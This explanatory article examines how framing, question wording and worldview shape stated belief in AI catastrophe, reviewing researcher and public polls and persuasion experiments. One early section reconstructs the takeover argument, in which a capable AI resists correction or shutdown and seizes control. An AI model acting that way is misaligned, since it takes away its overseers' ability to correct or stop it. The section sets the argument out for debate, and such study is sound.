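# How framing and worldview affect belief in AI catastrophe, and how to test it

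## What does it mean to say that framing or worldview shapes fear of AI catastrophe?

AI catastrophe means human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, caused by artificial intelligence. Some AI researchers think it could happen within years, while other writers find the idea close to absurd. People also disagree about why anyone believes that it will or won't happen. One common explanation is framing, the way a speaker, journalist or survey presents the issue. Another is worldview, the general and lasting beliefs about society, nature, technology and history that a person held before encountering any argument about AI.

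Both explanations became prominent in September 2026, when warnings of catastrophe reached a mass audience. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humans might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepted that AI carries many real risks but rejected the risk of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. The chance of AI catastrophe that a person gives when asked is a stated probability, often called p(doom) in the field. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

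Critics have explained this fear in ways that have little to do with the reasons for it. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry has set the terms of debate by drawing on a long cultural history of stories about intelligent machines. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, points out that a warning of extinction also advertises how powerful the product is. Believers, in turn, accuse critics of ignoring the arguments. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, complains that many progressive critics dismissed the September warnings "reflexively" as marketing, even though Coxon was attacking the company he had just left. The blogger Scott Alexander has accused the psychologist Steven Pinker of promoting people who say that believers are afraid only because they are male, or who distrust believers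 because of their unconventional lives. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, disputes the accusation but maintains that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous".

Some of these explanations can be checked, including the idea that the warnings are a commercial ploy. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, in which more than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of AI catastrophe. Alexander adds that the company leaders now issuing warnings were issuing the same ones before they had companies. This is good evidence that the fear did not begin as a sales technique, but it leaves open whether sincere warnings also help to sell the product. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that talk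 of extinction had driven investment, and thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development. Neither point explains why members of the public believe the warnings.

### The argument and the main reply

The argument for catastrophe, as Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, starts from the difficulty of saying exactly what we want a machine to do. King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and then could not eat. Whatever final goal a capable system ends up with, certain intermediate goals will serve it, such as staying switched on, acquiring resources and keeping the final goal unchanged; philosophers call this instrumental convergence. A system that can improve its own design might also become far more capable than any person, perhaps quickly. When people notice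 that its goal differs from theirs and try to correct it or shut it down, the system has a reason to resist and the ability to succeed. Humanity then loses control and may never regain it. (Misuse is a separate route. Someone who designs a pathogen with AI's help does not need a machine with goals of its own.)

The main sceptical reply is that this reasoning misunderstands intelligence. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) quotes Pinker's argument that believers imagine a single quantity of power, extrapolate it from animals to dull humans to clever ones, and arrive at an all-knowing machine. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that much of what it would need to know comes only from observation and experiment. He also objects to the number of assumptions involved, describing believers as "throwing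 in one dubious assumption after another" in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces. Others add that before any disaster, people would have to build the system, give it control of factories or weapons, and then fail to turn it off.

Alexander answers that the argument needs only the common-sense premise that each generation of models is more intelligent than the last, and no reason for progress to stop just short of the human level. Swoboda and colleagues doubt the later checkpoints, because a machine better than people at planning and persuasion could probably talk or trade its way past them. But this answer assumes the broad, general kind of intelligence that Pinker denies. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether skill at a growing number of tasks adds up to power over people, and studying the psychology of those who believe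 it does can't settle that question.

### Four claims that people run together

A person who says that fear of AI catastrophe is "all framing" or "just a worldview" may mean any of these:

- Framing changes the answer people give.
- Presentation changes what people believe.
- Worldview predicts who believes.
- The belief is unjustified.

Any one of these claims can be true while the rest are false. Two wordings of a survey question might get different results without anyone's opinion of AI changing. Worldview might perfectly predict belief in a population that no essay or film had ever influenced. And a belief might come largely from a well-told story and still be correct.

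### Framing and the answers people give

Researchers use "framing" for two different things. One is equivalence framing, which means putting logically identical information or questions in different words. The standard example comes from a 1981 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one version, the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent chose the first programme. In the other version, 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The outcomes were the same, but only 22 per cent chose the first programme.

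Even these two versions may not be quite equivalent. The psychologist David Mandel reported in 2014 that many readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, in which case the two versions do not describe the same programme to them. Anyone who rewords a question about AI has the same problem. "A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe" and "a 90 per cent chance of avoiding it" are mathematically equivalent, but a researcher still has to find out whether people read them that way.

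Emphasis framing stresses some considerations about a subject over others, so it changes the content as well as the wording. In a 1997 experiment by the political scientists Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley, students watched one of two local television news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally held in Ohio. One report focused on free speech and the other on the danger of disorder. Students who saw the free-speech report were more willing to let the Klan hold rallies and make speeches. The reports gave viewers different things to think about, and a reasonable person may change their mind when reminded of a relevant consideration, so the effect wasn't merely due to wording. Most of what people call the framing of AI is emphasis framing. For example, an article about machines escaping control and an article about job losses differ in subject, whatever their tone.

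Researchers can show that framing changes answers by giving different wordings to comparable groups at the same time and comparing the replies. Comparing published polls is a poor substitute. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 per cent of American liberals and 44 per cent of conservatives are concerned about AI causing the end of humanity, while Quinnipiac found 73 per cent concerned about a "potential threat" to survival. Quinnipiac's softer phrase may explain its higher figure, but so may differences in the answer options, sample or date.

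### Presentation and belief

An answer on a questionnaire is only a sign of a belief, and either can change without the other. The claim that presentation changes belief is therefore more ambitious than the claim that it changes answers. It depends on distinguishing a text's argument content from its presentation. Argument content is the text's premises, evidence and inferences. Presentation is everything else about the text that can change while the content stays the same, such as style, vividness, story form and the named source.

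*AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped write, could frighten readers through its argument or through its storytelling. Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with the forecast's most frightening passage, in which an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities and sends drones after the survivors. A reader who finishes the scenario more afraid may have followed its reasoning about how companies and governments would behave, or may simply remember the drones. Absorption in a story, which psychologists call narrative transportation, is one way storytelling could increase fear.

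For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 and found wide agreement that the dominant stories about AI, whether of salvation or takeover, distract and mislead the public. This is evidence of the scholars' opinions, but the study did not measure anyone's beliefs before and after hearing such a story.

The best-known account of how presentation could matter is the elaboration likelihood model, developed by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, which describes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people weigh the reasons they are given, and strong reasons persuade them more than weak ones. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues, such as who is speaking or how long the text is. People are more likely to weigh the reasons when they have the motivation and ability to do so, for example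 when they have a stake in the question, some background knowledge and a quiet room. The routes are two ends of a scale, and most people usually do some of each.

Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested the idea in 1981. Students heard a case for requiring a comprehensive exam for graduation. Some were led to believe the rule might begin the following year at their own university, and others that it might begin in ten years, after they had left. The researchers varied whether the arguments were strong or weak, and attributed them either to an expert commission or to a local high school class. Students who might have to take the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while the others responded mainly to the source. In a 1984 experiment, Petty and Cacioppo found that nine arguments persuaded readers with little at stake more than three did, even when the arguments were weak.

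The model applies to sceptics of AI catastrophe as well as believers. Ball observes that the press took Coxon's warning on trust, on the assumption that the people who make the technology "surely" know best. A reader who dismisses the warning because it came from the AI industry is also relying on the source, and has examined the argument no more closely. Relying on a source can be reasonable, though. Marcus notes that Coxon was well placed to report what people inside two AI companies think, but less well placed on some of the other matters he discussed.

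Testing whether presentation changes belief requires an experiment. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an essay makes people more afraid of AI catastrophe. Surveying people who have already read it would not answer this, because people who choose to read such essays differ from people who don't. The researcher instead uses random assignment, letting chance decide who reads the essay. With enough participants, the groups are then alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. The other participants, called the comparison group, usually read a placebo text, such as a history of lighthouses, that is similar in length and form but contains no argument about AI catastrophe. This keeps the groups from differing merely because only one of them spent ten minutes reading.

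A before-and-after survey asks everyone the same question at the start and again at the end. If the average stated probability rises from 10 to 16 per cent among people who read the essay, and from 10 to 12 per cent among those who read about lighthouses, the essay accounts for four of the six points. Asking the question at the start makes the estimate more precise, but it also lets participants learn what the study is about, and some will stick to their first answer to look consistent.

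Some participants will also change their answers because they guess what the researcher wants to hear. This is called a demand effect, and a placebo text only partly protects against it. Someone who has just read two thousand words on the end of humanity can guess the purpose of the next question, while someone who has read about lighthouses probably can't. The placebo comparison also measures the effect of the whole essay, reasons and style together. To isolate the effect of presentation, the researcher has to compare two versions of the essay that make the same argument in different ways. Participants in both groups can then see equally well that the study is about AI, so a demand effect is less likely to explain the difference between them.

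### Worldview and who believes

Researchers can't assign worldviews at random, so the evidence about their effect is correlational. Researchers measure people's general outlook and their belief about AI, preferably in that order and some time apart, and test whether outlook predicts belief in a sample that resembles the population.

The YouGov figures show how easily such a result can mislead. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, so political identity barely predicted concern. In the later poll, the figures were 61 per cent for liberals and 44 per cent for conservatives. Political identity is only a rough stand-in for worldview, but if worldviews are lasting, it is hard to explain the new gap by anything liberals have always believed. More probably, something that happened between the polls, such as news coverage, party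 politics or the conduct of AI companies, led liberals to connect their existing outlook with fear of AI. The mix of people who call themselves liberal may also have changed.

If people's worldviews predict their fear of AI catastrophe, that doesn't show that worldview causes the fear, still less that the fear is biased. People with different outlooks often know different things and trust different institutions for reasons they could defend. If someone who has studied industrial accidents worries more about AI than someone who has studied failed prophecies, their backgrounds have shaped their beliefs partly by giving them different evidence.

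### Whether the belief is justified

Evidence that framing or worldview shapes fear of AI catastrophe can't establish on its own that the fear is unjustified, or that scepticism is. If frightening prose doubled readers' stated probability of catastrophe, specifying a machine's goals would still be as hard as before. But an experiment could show, for example, that an audience finds a flawed argument as convincing as a sound one, which would be a reason to give that audience's opinion less weight. Whether a belief's causes can ever count against it is both a philosophical and a psychological question.

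Evidence about a belief's premises bears directly on whether the belief is justified. In his letter to Pinker, Alexander says that Pinker guessed in 2022 that larger models would keep failing at simple sums, and that GPT-4 then did them without trouble, which counts against a sceptical premise about machines. Alexander also tells Pinker that "you're just being stubborn", but that is a claim about Pinker and, even if true, is not evidence about machines.

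## How far does the wording of a survey question change the answer?

The probability people give for an AI catastrophe depends partly on how the question is worded, even if no essay or film has influenced them. This is also true of AI researchers, although they know the subject and are used to numbers.

### What AI researchers answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey that the research organisation AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023. The respondents were 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15 per cent of those invited. Each person saw one of three questions about AI catastrophe, chosen at random. The general question asked how probable it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The second version specified human inability to control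 advanced AI systems as the cause. The third limited the general question to the next 100 years.

Nearly everyone also answered a broader question. They had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100 per cent among the possible long-run results for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Subject of the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
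|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Catastrophe from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Catastrophe from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| An "extremely bad" result, assuming such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

Some of these answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe from loss of control can't be more probable than one from AI advances in general. Yet the researchers asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high as those asked the general question. The gap in the means is unlikely to be due to chance, and the 2022 survey found one in the same direction. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman reported something similar in 1983. Professional forecasters gave a higher probability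 to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet relations than other forecasters gave to a break in relations for any reason.

The low mean for "extremely bad" results is even odder, because it comes from the same pool of people. The category is at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment, and the question presupposes that very capable machines will exist, which should raise the figure. A likely explanation is that having to divide 100 per cent among several outcomes made people leave some for the good ones.

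The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent for every version of the question, but the share of researchers giving catastrophe at least a 10 per cent chance ranged from 38 to 51 per cent. Someone quoting a single number could therefore fairly report either "half of AI researchers" or "over a third of AI researchers" from the same survey.

Wording had a larger effect on dates. Some researchers said how many years it would take for machines to have a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at every task. Others gave the chance of this happening within a fixed number of years, such as 10, 20 or 50. Both groups were describing the same probability curve, so this is equivalence framing. However, the curve reached 50 per cent after 17 years in the group that gave years and after 34 years in the group that gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues do not know which method is more accurate and gave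 them equal weight.

In the same survey, the 50 per cent date was 2047 when the question concerned all tasks and 2116 when it concerned all occupations. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year difference may be a framing effect, but it may also come from two other differences in how the questions were asked. The people who answered about occupations had first thought about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, and only the people who answered about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

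A survey can still track changes in opinion when its answers depend on wording. Even the longer of the two estimates for tasks, 34 years, was shorter than the combined estimate of 37 years from 2022, so expected timelines had shortened. Some changes of wording also have no clear effect. Adding an example about biased AI models to the definition of "AI safety research" made no detectable difference to how many researchers wanted more of it.

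The 2023 figures are now old, but nothing has clearly replaced them. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but, according to its *FAQ*, had not released the results as of October 2025. In the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, the share giving at least a 10 per cent chance was only slightly above the top of the 2023 range, and wording alone could explain a difference that small. As recently as November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked AI models, instead of people, the general question from 2023 word for word. In another recent survey, which Sandle (2026) describes in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but support for a policy can't be converted into a probability.

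Reusing the 2023 question does not guarantee comparable answers either. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people attending an event at Harvard answered an adapted version, and the median was in the 40 to 60 per cent range. They had chosen to attend, which is probably the main reason their answers differed from those in 2023. But the adapted question also added a remark about "unimpeded" development, offered ranges instead of a blank for a number, and was asked more than two years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends questioning the same panel of experts repeatedly, which is more informative because it shows how individual opinions change.

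### Do the questions presuppose the danger?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at everything, and he thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part, complained that the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism.

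Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers take the risk seriously, and that at least one survey should include the question. AI Impacts answers the charge of biased wording by pointing out that respondents were randomly assigned different versions of the question. If one loaded phrase had produced the result, the other versions should have given something different, but their medians were 5 or 10 per cent. Half of the respondents also considered everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction.

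Dietterich's objection fails on the point about assuming powerful machines. None of the three catastrophe questions makes that assumption, and the one question that does produced the lowest mean. But random assignment measures only the effect of differences between wordings, not the effect of what they have in common. All of these questions mention extinction and ask for a number, so a researcher who had never considered the possibility must still write something, and zero may feel overconfident.

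AI Impacts also reports that researchers who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5 per cent median as everyone else. This is good evidence that the result did not come from enthusiasts being more likely to take the survey. But it also means that many of the answers of 5 per cent came from people who said they had barely thought about the subject, and these may be closer to guesses made on the spot than to settled beliefs.

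A survey can avoid the presupposition by not mentioning catastrophe. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked them an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 per cent wrote about existential risk, and a further 4 per cent about alignment and control. Malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10 per cent) and misinformation (9 per cent) were more common. O'Donovan and colleagues describe this as a corrective to the attention extinction receives, and criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as forecasters.

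The 3 per cent and the 5 per cent median measure different things, so both can be right. A researcher who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and a near certainty of more disinformation can reasonably name disinformation as the greater worry. In the AI Impacts survey itself, 86 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found the same gap between ways of asking. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth out of 24 risks when experts chose their three greatest concerns, but twentieth when specialists rated severity. The open question does show that catastrophe is not the first concern most researchers think of, which the AI Impacts questions could not have revealed.

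### What the public answers

Polls of the public vary much more. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults at the end of October 2025. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of them thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 per cent that it would escape human control.

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, surveyed 2,444 Americans. Only 9 per cent thought extinction from AI at least "moderately likely" within 10 years, and 22 per cent within 50 years. Some of the gap between these figures and 53 per cent may be a real rise in concern over two and a half years, but not all of it, because a YouGov poll from the same month already found that 44 per cent thought extinction from AI somewhat or very likely. YouGov's question had no time limit, so people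 may have had the distant future in mind. The two pollsters also offered different answer options, and nobody knows whether one person's "somewhat likely" is another's "slightly likely". Someone could consistently think extinction unlikely within 10 years but likely eventually, so it is a mistake to report either pollster's figures without saying what time limit, if any, the question set.

The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. In 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about the possibility of AI ending the human race, and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities points out that the word might refer to how probable the event is, how bad it would be, or how anxious the person feels about it. Almost anyone would find the end of the human race concerning if it happened. When Rethink Priorities instead asked how much people worried in daily life about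 the negative effects of AI, 72 per cent said a little or not at all.

Even the choice of noun can change the answer. In March 2026, 41 per cent of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Three years earlier, 46 per cent were concerned that AI would. AI is a technology, so the broader question should draw at least as much concern. The different dates and samples make this weaker evidence than the researchers' inconsistent answers about loss of control, but in both cases a specific danger attracted more concern than the general category that contains it.

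General attitudes to AI were even less stable. A Monmouth University poll in January 2023 found that only 9 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, whereas Rethink Priorities found 48 per cent three months later. Monmouth described AI as computers that can "think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile robots, and it gave them fewer levels of good and harm to choose from. Rethink Priorities could not determine which of these differences was responsible.

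Fewer people name AI as a likely cause of human extinction when the question doesn't mention it. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. An estimated 9 per cent of the public would name AI, compared with 58 per cent for climate change, 42 per cent for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37 per cent for pandemics. In a 2023 YouGov poll that supplied a list and allowed up to three choices, 17 per cent picked AI.

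People therefore chose AI nearly twice as often from the list as in the open version. They chose climate change less often from the list, at only 38 per cent, probably because most people ticked about two items there but filled in all three blanks in the open version. AI's share rose even though people were choosing fewer risks, which makes that result more striking. Perhaps people don't think of AI until they see it, and then find it plausible. Or they do think of it but fear looking silly, and feel reassured that the answer is respectable when they see it listed. Rethink Priorities had looked for such embarrassment in its American poll by asking people to guess how many others believed in extinction from AI. The average guess was 18 per cent, double the 9 per cent who said they believed in it themselves, though people may just be bad at guessing what others think.

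### Boxes, sliders and buttons

The way people enter an answer can change it as well. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, members of the American public gave a probability of catastrophe before and after reading one of eleven short texts about AI. Some typed a number, some moved a slider, and others clicked a button showing a range. Those with buttons gave substantially lower probabilities before reading the text. Two of the buttons were for "less than 1 per cent" and "1 to 5 per cent", and AI Impacts suspects that seeing them made a low answer feel acceptable. Across all formats, the mean was 24 per cent and the median 11 per cent.

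People who used the slider also changed their answers more often in both directions, which AI Impacts suggests is because it is hard to set a slider to the same position twice. In a persuasion experiment, some of these changes would look like people changing their minds.

Asking people to fill in a percentage also distorts their answers. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed in 1999 that some people write "50 per cent" to mean that they have no idea. A few such answers can raise the mean a good deal, which is one reason to report medians too.

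A 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which both AI Impacts papers on the expert survey discuss, found by far the largest effect of format. College graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI to be nearly a million times lower when the researchers first showed them examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". That is roughly the difference between 5 per cent and 1 in 20 million.

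AI Impacts doubts that the researchers' 5 per cent conceals such a tiny number. A person whose real estimate was 0.0001 per cent and who felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1. Plenty of researchers also gave answers well above 5 per cent, which are hard to explain as rounded-up tiny numbers, and those who had thought most about the issue gave similar or somewhat higher figures. This argument is persuasive, but it does not show which format is right for the public. The lightning example may also have pulled answers down by suggesting what a normal answer looks like, just as the buttons did. Someone whose answer can move a millionfold in this way probably had no particular number in mind beforehand.

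### Agreeing with the extinction statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a one-sentence statement that many leading AI researchers and executives signed. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Pollsters soon asked Americans about the statement, and 59 per cent agreed and 26 per cent disagreed.

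The 59 per cent figure does not show how many people expect extinction, because the sentence they were responding to contains no probability. Someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent may agree because 1 per cent of eight billion lives is 80 million, while someone who puts it at 20 per cent may disagree because they think nothing can be done. People who agree must also accept a comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, so someone who worries about AI but worries more about nuclear war has no obvious way to answer.

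The reasons people gave for rejecting the statement support this. In a follow-up survey with new participants, 36 per cent of those who disagreed said that other priorities mattered more, often naming climate change or the two risks in the statement itself. About 23 per cent denied that AI would cause extinction, and 22 per cent said that AI was not a threat yet. Smaller groups trusted people to keep AI under control (9 per cent), mentioned its benefits (9 per cent) or thought it incapable of such harm (5 per cent). Only 3 per cent mentioned science fiction. Younger people cited other priorities more often than older people did (43 against 28 per cent).

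These are the reasons people gave, which may not be why they rejected the statement. Even so, a campaigner who assumed that everyone who rejected it thought AI was harmless would misunderstand the largest group of objectors.

### What a better measure includes

A survey of belief in AI catastrophe should use several wordings and assign them at random. One version might refer to AI in general and another to loss of control, and both could appear with and without a time limit. Asking about extinction and disempowerment separately is also worthwhile. AI Impacts concedes that its combined question leaves unclear how much of the probability the researchers it surveyed placed on everyone dying, and that the word "extinction" may bring different causes to mind. In an experiment, each participant should see the same wording before and after the text, and the wordings should be divided evenly between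 people who read the essay and people who read the placebo text. The wording then affects both groups equally, so its effect cancels out when the groups are compared.

The answer scale should allow for very small probabilities. A participant who thinks the chance is one in 50,000 can't say so on a slider marked in whole percentages. Options running from "less than 1 in a million" through 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 to "more than 1 in 2" would solve that, but would also suggest that tiny answers are normal. Since every scale suggests something about which answers are normal, it makes sense to give half of the participants an ordinary percentage box instead and check whether the essay has a similar effect in both groups.

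Participants should rate other risks on the same scale. Geologists and astronomers can estimate the chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike from the record of past impacts, and it is far below 1 in 10,000 per century. A participant who gives asteroids 10 per cent and AI 15 per cent evidently tends to give high percentages, so the 15 should not be taken literally. Rankings also seem to change less than percentages when the question format changes. AI ranked below nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroids both when British people wrote their own list of risks and when a Rethink Priorities poll supplied one. Recent polls still allow such comparisons. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 55 per cent of Americans chose nuclear war as one of the most likely causes of extinction, 34 per cent chose climate change and 26 per cent chose a pandemic.

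The survey should also include something other than a probability, such as a question about policy. Support for a pause in AI research changed fairly little with the wording in 2023. It was 58 to 61 per cent across YouGov's wordings and 51 per cent in Rethink Priorities' more neutral version, which mentioned that some technology leaders opposed a pause. But people support such policies for many reasons. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 Americans think it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many want it to protect workers. A lorry driver who fears for his job may want AI slowed down without thinking about extinction.

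Behaviour is harder to fake than an opinion, provided that the behaviour depends on the belief being tested. SmarterArticles notes that people who say AI may destroy humanity go on using chatbots, but this doesn't show that they are insincere, because giving up a chatbot would not noticeably reduce the danger. A better test would give participants a small bonus and let them keep it or divide it among several charities, one of which works on preventing AI catastrophe. Their choices would still depend on what they thought of that charity.

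## Do headlines, essays, books and talks change what people believe?

People who have just read or heard a case for AI catastrophe tend to rate the danger higher than before, but usually only slightly. The evidence is fairly good for headlines and essays, which researchers have tested in experiments, but weaker for books, talks and news events, because people weren't randomly assigned to encounter them. In all these cases, people encountered the argument and its presentation together, so any effect could come from either.

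### Headlines

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024 (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Another group read headlines about harms AI already causes, a third read headlines about its benefits, and the comparison group read nothing.

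The two political scientists started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would read about different subjects in much the same tone. The experiments therefore test emphasis framing. The researchers also preregistered their 69 hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data so that they couldn't pick out a result afterward and present it as their original idea. Even if all 69 were false, three or four would look true by the usual standard of statistical significance, so the paper also gives results adjusted for the number of tests.

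After reading the headlines about catastrophe, participants rated AI as more capable of causing one. On a five-point scale, the average rise was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 people in every 100 moving up one step and the rest not moving. Both results hold up after the adjustment. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31, but that result does not hold up. It is about 3 per cent of the scale's range, compared with 6 per cent on the five-point scale in the same experiment.

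The question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem, so these figures are not changes in how likely people thought the problem was to happen. A person may think that AI could do something terrible without expecting it to. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the ambiguity after the first experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. Participants rated the impact of a catastrophe about the same as that of present harms, so some of them were probably picturing something milder than everyone dying.

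The comparison group read no placebo text, so a demand effect may account for some of the rise. The experiments also can't show whether the effect outlasted the session.

### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

A common complaint about warnings of extinction is that they draw attention away from harms AI is already doing, such as reproducing social biases or spreading misinformation. If this were true of individuals, reading about catastrophe should have made participants less concerned about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi measured that concern in several ways:

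| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after catastrophe headlines | Significant after adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
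| Impact if they occurred | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Impact if they occurred | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

Only one of the seven figures is negative. It is also the largest, and on its own it would lend some support to the complaint, but the third experiment used the same question with more people and found no drop. Participants also still rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, even right after reading about catastrophe. So there is good reason to doubt that a few headlines about extinction make a reader care less about bias or misinformation.

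The experiments do not settle whether talk of extinction distracts institutions, though, which is often what critics have in mind. Participants could rate both catastrophe and misinformation highly because each had its own scale, but a parliament has a limited number of sitting days, and a research funder that pays for work on runaway AI has less left for work on biased hiring software. Officials might be just as worried about bias as before and still spend the year on extinction because a minister asked them to. To find out, researchers would need to count hearings, grants, staff and column inches over time, and compare institutions that took up the subject of extinction with similar ones that did not. Years of coverage might also affect individuals in a way that five headlines don't.

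### Essays

An older, less tidy experiment tested much longer texts and included a placebo and a follow-up a month later. Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog to take part in 2016 and reported the outcome in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. Each person read one of five texts, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four argued that AI was dangerous: a popular introduction from the website Wait But Why, a draft of Alexander's own FAQ on superintelligence, and essays by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The placebo was an article by the physicist Sean Carroll about whether we live in a computer simulation.

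Alexander removed the authors' names, and 67 per cent of participants had no idea who had written their text. Seventy per cent said they had read all of it. His main outcome, chosen in advance, was the answer to "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?" on a scale from 1 to 10. About half of the participants answered both before and after reading, and average concern rose by half a point. Together, the four AI essays left readers significantly more concerned than the placebo did, but the differences between the four could have been due to chance. Cantor commented that his essay was about a fifth as long as the others, so length seems to have mattered less than one might expect.

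Participants also rated the likelihood of each step of the argument. The average rating rose from 6.4 to 6.8 for a superintelligent AI turning hostile, from 6.8 to 7.1 for a hostile one defeating humanity, and from 5.7 to 5.9 for human-level AI arriving before 2100. It stayed at 7.3 for human-level AI becoming superintelligent within 30 years. The essays stressed different steps, but Alexander found little sign that each one raised belief mainly in the steps it stressed. The data were too noisy to be sure why, but he suggested that people who became more worried in general then raised their ratings for every step. If so, readers were accepting the conclusion first and adjusting the premises to fit.

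A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained, and readers of each AI essay were still more concerned than readers of the placebo. However, one commenter pointed out that 3,627 people had filled in the first survey and only 2,347 the second, a loss of 35 per cent. This can't explain the original half-point rise, because people gave their before and after answers in the same survey, but it could make the effect look more durable than it was. For example, if the people who came back kept 0.3 points of the rise and the dropouts lost all of it, the average over everyone would be 0.2 points, or 40 per cent of the original effect. Dropout could also make the effect look less durable than it was, since some people may have stayed away because the subject frightened them.

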